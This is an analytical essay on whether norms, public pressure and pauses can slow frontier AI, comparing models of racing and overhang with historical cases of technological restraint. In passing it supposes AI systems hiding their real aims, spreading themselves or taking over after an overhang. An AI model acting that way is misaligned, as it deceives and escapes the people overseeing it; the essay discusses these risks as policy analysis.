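In American politics, the argument is mostly about China. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him that May whether the government could pause AI if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. In July the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which described the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

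Company leaders have made similar arguments. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the United States was ahead of China, but not by much time. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the senators that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely.

This argument is Dafoe's mechanism with two groups, and it gives a government that would like to slow down a reason not to. The government is in the position of a player in Grace's game who is sure that the rival will build. The argument also serves companies that want fewer rules, because they can say that each rule helps China. Dafoe observes that fear of losing a strategic position to an adversary can be a powerful motive in domestic politics. That makes the argument effective whether or not it is true, so it needs to be checked against what rivals are doing.

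### A closing window

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could restrain AI now but may soon be unable to, even if they later decide that they must. He works at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt. His August paper starts from a proposed agreement in which states would ban training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track newly made chips, restrict research that would get around the limit, and let rivals verify all of this. He argues that states would need nearly the same apparatus to slow AI down as to stop it.

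He then lists fifteen developments that could put such an agreement out of reach, and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| What the development affects | Development | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Difficult |
| Control of chips | Developers find ways to fool the monitoring | Possible |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms cut the computing power needed; new methods make size limits obsolete | Almost impossible |
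| Limits on training | Developers train one model across many small sites; limits on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can spread by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will punish violators | Possible |

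The classification is Barnett's own judgment, and he gives no probabilities or dates. He says nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he wants governments to act early.

Three of the four developments that he thinks governments could reverse are political, while the five he thinks almost impossible to reverse are all technical. Voters might turn against companies that had become too powerful, or push a reluctant government to accept inspections, but they couldn't undo the discovery of an efficient algorithm. This is a problem for any strategy that relies on norms, because norms can take decades to spread, as women's suffrage did. People who rely on AI for work or companionship may also come to oppose any limit on it.

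### The first builder's reward

Competition can override every norm only if whoever builds a more powerful AI first gains something that latecomers cannot. Two historical cases suggest that such a lead might not last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project. Ord found that Soviet spies got past the project's security, and he expects key ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate, which would leave rivals close behind. England's machines leaked too, and such leaks make it hard both to keep a technology from others and to stay ahead of them.

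Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that the deepest military effects of technological change may come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, rather than from single weapons. An army or an economy has to find many uses for such a technology before it gains much, so if AI is one, getting it a few months late may matter little. Smith's claim that the most widely adopted technology will win also implies that deployment matters more than reaching a given capability first.

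Restraint would be much easier if the winner did not take everything, as the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 in the model by Roussel and colleagues assume. If the loser instead received half of what the winner did, two evenly matched states that trusted each other would pause once losing control was about 0.3 times as bad as winning was good. Each would pause even against a racing rival once losing control was about 3.9 times as bad as winning was good.

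AI that could do AI research might change this, because a developer could use it to improve its next system. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. Barnett expects models of this kind to drive rapid progress in algorithms. The first builder's chance of a lasting advantage therefore depends largely on how fast AI can speed up its own development, and we can't learn that from nuclear history or the Industrial Revolution.

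### Whether rivals are racing

Hatz reports that scholars tend not to call the overall competition over AI an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. Many prefer "technology race", which they accept could include an arms race in military AI. The wording matters because countries can compete in AI without all trying to build a superintelligence first. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, concentrated on deploying AI across industry and public services. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do train models near the frontier, so an American government can't assume that China would stay behind if the United States slowed down.

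A race can also exist because each side believes that it does. Dafoe admits that this complicates his theory. If leaders adopt a technology because they imagine losing to a rival, a critic can say that their ideas drive them rather than competition. The critic may be right in some cases, and ideas are easier to change than military facts. For instance, one of the works Hatz reviewed found that the American and Soviet space programs competed partly for prestige. A norm could change what brings a country prestige.

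How one side talks about the race also affects what the other will agree to. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to another work in Hatz's review. An American government that says it wants global dominance in AI gives China the same reason to distrust any proposal to slow down together.

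### What one defector can do

The claim that a single defector is enough to override a norm is strongest when the defector already leads. If the most advanced company ignores a norm that every other company follows, the frontier moves about as fast as before. If the leaders stop and a company a year behind them continues, the frontier doesn't move until that company catches up, and then it moves at that company's pace.

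Most of the world can't defect in this way today. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of the computing power. He thinks if a few states refused to comply, others might manage them with diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. Those measures go well beyond disapproval, so a norm would need the support of governments willing to use them. More actors will also be able to defect if training keeps getting cheaper.

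Once a dangerous model exists, a single defector could defeat a norm against using it. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett says that no one yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A norm against training a dangerous model would have to restrain only the few organizations that can afford to train one, rather than everyone with a copy, which is why Barnett wants governments to stop the training.

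### The worth of a temporary delay

Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive can still care a great deal about when. Bostrom himself says that the results of new capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive and on the surrounding laws and culture, and that people need not use every capability they have. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which engineers could have developed before the car so that drivers didn't have to wait decades for it. Grace argued that a delay in frontier AI could give safety researchers the same kind of head start.

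But Dafoe also thinks that some safety research would happen anyway, because companies can't sell AI assistants that misbehave. He suggests that without researchers who worried about advanced AI, the main techniques for training assistants to behave as people want might have arrived roughly two years later. Extra time would help most with problems that customers don't notice, such as an AI system hiding its real aims.

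A badly designed pause could also use up the time governments have left to act. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need to limit research as well as training. If a pause stopped only the largest training runs, chips would keep spreading and algorithms would keep improving. Frontier AI could then be harder to restrain when the pause ended than when it began.

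## The case that pressure redirects AI development more than it slows it

Public pressure can change a lot about AI without changing when the next frontier model arrives. For example, neighbors who block a data center may only move it to another county. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously expect most pressure to work this way. They accept that some companies would respond to disapproval, but doubt that this would slow the frontier much or that a delay would make anyone safer.

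### Who feels the shame

The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He asked why people who feared AI didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered that shame would do most harm to "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that if they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook. He described the choice as getting superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and said he had made up the dates.

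In this example, shame slows AI by four years. Alexander doubted that a four-year delay was worthwhile if a less careful company then built the superintelligence. He conceded that a thirty-year delay might be, because safety research could advance so far in that time that even skeptics would use it.

Regulation could single out the careful companies in the same way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to Grace's essay on slowing AI. If the public demanded limits on companies that say they are building AGI, the limits might bind the companies with AGI safety teams and miss others that describe the same work as building powerful tools.

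Worry about AI has also created new developers, since employees who leave a company over safety can start another competitor at the frontier. Anthropic began when safety researchers left OpenAI to found what they billed as a more safety-conscious company. By the time Alexander wrote, it had raised $580 million, mostly from people persuaded by that pitch.

Grace thinks people overrate how much it matters who builds superintelligence. If nobody knows how to make it safe, one built by a worried company will be about as dangerous as one built by a careless company. Her argument is weaker if safety methods exist but take time and money, because then the danger depends a lot on whether the builder will use them.

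There is also some reason to think that a halt by the leader would slow its rivals. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of two competing countries, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas:

$$\text{follower's speed} = \text{own research} + \delta \times (\text{leader's capability} - \text{follower's capability})$$

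Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, leaving less to copy. Gan starts from a forecasting group's judgment that a rival six months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that had stopped. In his model, this requires about 81% of the rival's progress at the start to come from the leader's ideas. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. By this reasoning, shaming the leading company causes a longer delay if its closest competitor has little money than if it is a rich company like Facebook.

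A leader that slows down without stopping can increase the overall risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk lowered the chance that the leader would cause a catastrophe but raised the chance that one of the two countries would. The ceiling slowed the leader mostly near the end of the race, which let the rival catch up when both systems were very capable.

If Alexander is right, customers, researchers and computing power should move to companies that ignored the pressure after a campaign against the careful ones, while capabilities keep advancing at nearly the same rate. A change in market share would be weak evidence by itself, since companies also lose customers over price or quality. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a model out of caution and a less cautious rival then releasing its equivalent.

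### What builds up during a pause

Even a pause that bound every company might gain less time than it seems to. Jeffrey Heninger explains the worry in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. Suppose a worldwide ban stopped all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ended completely. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and capabilities might jump. This unused capacity is called an overhang. Shah's other objection to Grace was that algorithms would improve too, and that a large overhang would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

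*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by the same economist, models a developer whose computing power doubles every six months. Its research speed at any given level of capability grows with the square root of its computing power. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the developer pauses for a year at the start, its computing power quadruples in the meantime, so it resumes work twice as fast as it would have started. The equations imply that the same progress then takes about 11 months, so the 12-month pause delays the more capable AI by about five months.

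The faster progress isn't necessarily more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the early pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to just over 70%, because the developer has only a relatively weak model in use while it waits and later spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because by then the model in use is already dangerous.

This result rests on the assumption that the danger of an advance depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. Gan acknowledges that if a quick jump is more dangerous than a slow climb of the same size, the rush after a pause could add more risk than the pause removed. His main figures also come from the forecasters' judgments, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it.

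Heninger looked for the same pattern in older technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines, and concluded that it is uncommon. AI Impacts reports a partial case in land speed records, but the catch-up didn't last and few people put much effort into the technology. The US navy between the world wars may look similar, but no other great power's navy does, and a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. The pattern's rarity is some evidence against a large rebound, though probably few of those industries had an input that improved as fast as AI chips do.

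Some researchers would rather use up an overhang of untapped abilities early, by drawing them all out of existing models so that nobody is surprised later. The AI company Conjecture objects in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that this itself speeds up progress. For example, for a few years only a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew that a model does better when prompted to reason step by step. Once the trick became public, companies trained their models to use it, and capabilities rose significantly.

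Most of the problem comes from lifting a ban all at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a halt with no set end date. Governments would lift it only when they had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, and they would permit more kinds of AI work as understanding improved. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes slowing progress instead of halting it. Chips would still pile up under either plan, though perhaps more slowly than Gan assumes, because investors who expected years of restraint would have less reason to buy them.

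The overhang argument predicts that after a pause, capabilities will rise faster than they did before and move back toward the old trend. If they instead resume at the old rate, the pause delayed all later progress by its full length. The training pauses at AI companies in 2026 had lasted only weeks by early October, which is too short to show which outcome follows.

### Learning by using and learning by waiting

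A rebound would matter less if people had used the pause to prepare for what followed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists, among the ways restraint could backfire, an overhang that hits a society that hasn't adapted. How well people can prepare depends on whether they learn about a technology mainly by using it or as time passes.

Waiting to release an AI tool can leave flaws undiscovered until people use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A careful audit might have caught the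 error, but nobody found it until hospitals used the tool.

Critics of a pause make a similar point about safety research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose system to study and worked mostly on theory, much of which has little bearing on today's models. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), however, argues that society's institutions are already fragile and need time to adapt to rapid change.

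*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may prove good or bad for society. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal something about which it is. The firm can't scale back down, and it is more eager to scale up than society would like because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. A regulator, who may know less than the firm and can't tell how the firm learns, wants the rule that does best in the worst case.

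The best rule turns out to be a cap that changes as information arrives. If $\ell_t$ is the scale the firm chooses in period $t$ and $\bar\ell_t$ is the cap, the penalty is

$$\phi_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_t \le \bar\ell_t \\ \infty & \text{if } \ell_t > \bar\ell_t \end{cases}$$

The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. It can stop raising the cap after bad news, but it never lowers it, because the technology can't shrink. If the firm stays below the cap, it probably expects to learn something important by waiting. Since the firm is more eager to expand than the regulator, society does at least as well by letting it wait. Expanding slowly makes it possible to stop at a smaller scale, but society loses some benefits if the technology proves good.

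Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that any rule with this guarantee must let the firm develop AI up to the cap without penalty. A general stigma on AI work would fail that test because it punishes developers at every level of capability, including levels the regulator would allow. But their model has only one firm, which can't escape the regulator, so it leaves out the less careful rivals that worried Alexander. It also doesn't show how much people would learn about frontier AI by waiting.

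Recording how people discover dangerous behavior in AI systems would help show how much knowledge developers lose when pressure delays releases but not training. If most discoveries come after release, a delay would leave developers knowing less about each model when they start on the next. If tests inside the companies find most of the problems, a delay would lose little knowledge and give everyone else more time to prepare.

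### Resistance to use

People mostly resist AI in the places where they encounter it. In Phoenix, people attacked and vandalized Waymo's self-driving vehicles. Brookings discusses these attacks alongside surveys from the same period. Three in five Americans said they would be uncomfortable with a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative, and 76% said they would not want to apply for a job where an algorithm evaluated applicants. Brookings expected such attitudes to slow businesses' adoption of AI. The surveys are years old and concern earlier systems.

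Narayanan and Kapoor separate four activities that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. Each can move at its own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways institutions use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, including the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They blame the delay in using newer methods largely on concerns about safety, which regulators often enforce.

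However, a lot of slow adoption has nothing to do with disapproval. Electric motors brought little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Habit could also explain much of that gap.

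Narayanan and Kapoor are not very concerned about rapid progress in AI laboratories, because they think the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan urges governments to promote diffusion, for instance by training workers, and warns that trying to restrict AI to a few actors makes shocks more sudden.

The best objection to this is that AI companies also use AI. A developer that uses each model to build the next, as in Gan's scenario, doesn't need hospitals or schools to adopt AI. Frontier development would then continue quickly despite public resistance, which would offer little protection against a system that became dangerous inside the company that built it.

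Resistance to using AI could still affect the laboratories by hurting their finances. *We Should Slow Down* describes the leading companies as needing to pay off debts and justify their valuations. If enough employers and public agencies refused AI for long enough, revenue would fall short, lenders would hesitate to finance more computing power, and capability would eventually grow more slowly too. But investors who expect enormous profits later may tolerate years of weak sales, and a company short of money might release its models sooner.

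If resistance acts mainly on adoption, scores on capability tests should rise much faster than the share of work that people do with AI. The history of electricity suggests that this gap would open even if nobody objected to AI, so its size doesn't show how much public opinion slows adoption. It would help to compare workplaces where AI is equally useful but public opposition varies. If workplaces that face little opposition adopt AI as slowly as those that face more, cost and habit explain the delay better than norms do.

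## What earlier technologies show about restraint

Earlier technologies offer evidence for three views of how norms might affect AI. People held back some technologies that would have made somebody rich or powerful, which suggests that norms can restrain AI too. In other cases, restraint ended once a rival stood to gain, which suggests that competition overrides norms. Some technologies were developed elsewhere, which suggests that pressure mostly redirects development. A lot therefore depends on which of these cases frontier AI most resembles.

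AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A builder who stops for fear of dying, as in Grace's games, would not count. The cases are therefore evidence on whether concern for others and disapproval can outweigh self-interest. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three of them in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and the deliberate infection of volunteers in vaccine trials.

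### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that it would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and benefit the world by $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No single country would receive all of those benefits, and Heninger estimates that a large country would gain something like $10 billion a year compared with its existing climate policies. A coastal city could build dikes for the same money or less, and an oil company that used geoengineering to protect its market might face a backlash. The incentive that any one of them resisted was therefore a hundredth of the estimated global benefit or less.

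Scientists were the first to object to geoengineering. Before 2006, publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate who edited a climate journal, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and the government agencies they advised rarely funded research on it. Environmental groups also fought individual experiments, often with indigenous allies. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the Saami people of Scandinavia helped stop a test in Sweden in 2021. In 2024, residents of Alameda, California, who said nobody had consulted them, ended a project that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier.

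Governments say they won't use geoengineering until they know it is safe, and opponents block the experiments that would help to settle whether it is. Norms explain only part of the delay. Reflective particles released into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet within months or a few years, and the worst damage from warming is still to come. A government therefore loses little by waiting to use the technology, though that isn't a good reason to put off research.

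This restraint has recently begun to weaken. In October 2025 the start-up Stardust Solutions announced it had raised $60 million, the largest investment so far in a solar geoengineering company. Its chief executive said it would not test outdoors until there were rules for such tests, according to Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026), but IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported plans for outdoor experiments as early as April 2026. A UN convention discourages large-scale use but does not explicitly prohibit small commercial studies.

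In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Reykjavik. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) links the field's new openness to growing pessimism about climate policy, since the United Nations now accepts that warming will exceed its 1.5-degree target. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage. If she is right, geoengineering may be starting to offer the competitive reward it lacked for decades.

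Many Americans have come to oppose geoengineering for reasons that few climate scientists share. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills to ban or restrict it during the latest session, Megan Husted reports in the Federation of American Scientists article *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. Only one became law, though Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida now have bans. Husted, who opposes such laws, blames a conspiracy theory that aircraft already spray people with chemicals.

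### Nuclear power

Countries with access to the same reactor technology made very different decisions about it. France began a large building program after the oil crisis of 1973, without a public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new plants, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident.

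In Germany, local protests against a nuclear plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party. Angela Merkel's government reversed an earlier decision to phase out nuclear power, but changed course after Fukushima, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 early deaths a year. The estimated benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion.

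The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators made new plants extremely expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, partly because the rules changed during construction. Heninger isn't sure whether activists intended the higher costs or regulators had no reason to care if anyone built a plant.

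His estimate of what Americans gave up starts with a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. He assumes that under better rules nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal:

$$800\text{ million MWh} \times \$20 = \$16\text{ billion a year}$$

Replacing that much coal would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. Replacing natural gas would prevent about 2,000 and save almost no money. Gas has already replaced much of the coal used in America, so the coal figures overstate what the country would gain by switching now.

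Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues for a purely economic explanation, that nuclear power lost its chance because it never got much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries did. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa suggests that opposition contributed to the high cost by leaving builders few plants to learn from. Construction costs rose in most countries after 1970, so American activists can't be the whole explanation. But costs did not rise in South Korea, which builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, so the increase was not inevitable.

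If opposition did raise costs, it slowed the technology's development as well as its use. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether the same would happen with dangerous AI, which developers might be able to improve without deploying it widely.

In *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), the sociologist Marco Giugni examined whether protest itself changed policy by comparing antinuclear, environmental and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland over about two decades. He considered three possibilities: protest changes policy directly, it does so indirectly by first winning over the public or politicians, or it works only when the public and powerful allies already agree with the protesters. He found most support for the third and little evidence that protest achieved much alone. The peace movement, which challenged national security policy, had the least success. Campaigners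 against frontier AI may face the same obstacle if governments come to treat AI mainly as a matter of national security.

The response to Fukushima fits Giugni's account. When the accident turned German opinion further against nuclear power, the country already had an organized anti-nuclear movement and a party in parliament that agreed with it. In France, where protesters had few allies in government, the nuclear program continued. Some of the restraint has since been reversed. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made energy supplies look less secure.

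### Infecting volunteers on purpose

An ordinary vaccine trial gives thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and waits for some of them to catch the disease. A human challenge trial deliberately infects vaccinated volunteers, so it needs fewer people and can finish in about two months. During the covid pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

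The objections were mostly ethical and had a long history. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Outrage over this and other abuses led Congress in 1974 to set up institutional review boards, committees that decide whether medical research is ethical. Heninger (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that these boards have good reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving a harmful study but credit the researchers when an approved study leads to a cure.

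By one estimate, challenge trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by two months. If the pandemic's American toll is spread evenly over 25 months, this would have saved the United States between $0.8 trillion and $1.8 trillion and about 90,000 to 110,000 lives. Comparing deaths before and after vaccines arrived suggests that only about 20,000 lives would have been saved. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study, which estimated that the trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months.

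The estimate of two months depends on having everything ready by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. Preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12 to 18 months, because researchers have to produce the virus safely and find the right dose, though Heninger thinks eight months is possible. Eight months from March 2020 would have been November, when the ordinary trials were already finishing. So even without ethical objections, slow preparation could have caused much of the delay, unless researchers had taken greater risks or begun preparing before the pandemic.

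The vaccine makers also had less to gain than society did. Pfizer or Moderna might have earned billions of dollars more by selling a vaccine two months earlier, a small fraction of the trillions that an earlier vaccine could have been worth to everyone else. In geoengineering and nuclear power, too, most of the benefit would have gone to people who didn't make the decision. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show people resisting strong temptations.

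### Genetic engineering in the laboratory and on the farm

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and loosened them within a few years as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

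The general halt lasted about seven months. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and no company yet had a product to sell. The scientists also acted out of self-interest, since they hoped to avoid stricter rules written by politicians. The halt is the best precedent for researchers stopping by agreement, but it doesn't show that one would survive strong commercial competition.

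Physicists had found it harder to cooperate before the Second World War. Leo Szilard urged them to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues published their results. In a study that Hatz reviewed, Grace judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous, but also found that his efforts probably helped to bring about later censorship and made physicists think harder about the uses of their work.

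Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops began more with consumers than with scientists. Seed companies and many farmers stood to profit, but shoppers who had just lived through the mad cow disease scare saw a risk and no benefit to themselves. Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, supermarkets removed the ingredients, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation, and more than half did.

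European farmers still plant very few genetically modified crops, but by the late 2010s farmers worldwide were growing them on about 190 million hectares, and Europe was importing modified soybeans to feed its livestock. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. Protectionism may explain some of Europe's policy, because the rules also kept out competing foreign crops. Still, public opposition held back a profitable technology in Europe for decades while the industry grew elsewhere. A country where the public turned against frontier AI might likewise lose its developers without slowing overall progress much.

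### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. In 1953 President Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, but Tannenwald argues that over the following decades officials came to regard using the weapons as unacceptable as well as unwise.

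Survey experiments suggest that the American public is less firmly opposed to using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. When a nuclear strike and a conventional one each had a 90% chance of destroying the site, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, about 51% did. In Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), about 56% preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. When the nuclear attack would kill two million civilians, about 48% still preferred it.

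Many respondents weighed advantages against disadvantages, which is not how people treat a taboo. But the experiments measured which option people preferred, not what they expected others to condemn. Bicchieri defines norms in terms of those expectations, so a president might feel bound by a norm among officials and allies even if many voters did not share it. The results do suggest that he couldn't count on voters to punish him for breaking it. Support for slower AI might similarly shrink once people believe that a particular model would save American lives.

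Restraint on testing nuclear weapons is easier to observe. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). North Korea carried out six of the recent tests. The treaty that bans all tests has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not, but the nuclear powers have mostly complied with it anyway.

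Self-interest probably helps sustain the halt in nuclear testing. The United States had tested more than 1,000 nuclear devices by the time it stopped in 1992, and it now relies on simulations and the data it collected. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. An AI company that was ahead might have a similar reason to welcome a general halt, which might give its rivals reason to suspect its motives.

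The rule against nuclear testing has come under strain since late 2025, when President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and told the Department of War to begin testing "on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order was confusing, because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and some observers thought he meant missiles. Russia replied that it would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). In November 2026, Russia said it was still keeping to its moratorium, in an interview covered by Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

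Suspicion of cheating has strained the restraint on nuclear testing even without a confirmed breach. Each country is willing to hold back while the others do, so a belief that one of them is cheating can end the arrangement even if it is false. The head of the test ban organization says its sensors can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world, but American officials are less confident. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment meant to help them detect the kind of muffled test they suspect China of conducting. A secret AI training run would give rivals even more room for suspicion because it produces no explosion to detect.

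### Landmines and the war in Ukraine

The 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines was a major success of the movement that Finnemore and Sikkink studied. No country left it in its first quarter-century. Then Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026, and Ukraine announced that it would suspend the treaty while at war with Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that the treaty does not allow this and that Ukraine has produced and used new mines, some of which it delivers by drone.

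All six governments gave security as their main reason for withdrawing, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, as The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports. The threat from Russia changed what each country believed it would lose by doing without mines, but neither seems to have concluded that mines are less cruel than it used to think.

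This is the clearest evidence in this section for Dafoe's argument that military competition limits which norms a country can keep. But the norm has not collapsed. The treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory. Norway has stayed in although it shares a border with Russia. Mines are useful to a country even if no other country in its region has them, so a few defectors are enough to cause a lot of harm. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

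The five countries that left the mine ban treaty are those on NATO's eastern edge that expected to need mines most. Likewise, the governments and companies most likely to abandon a norm against frontier AI would be those with the most to gain from breaking it.

### Embryos and edited babies

For decades, scientists in many countries have followed a rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. At around 14 days, the embryo begins to form a body axis and can no longer split into twins.

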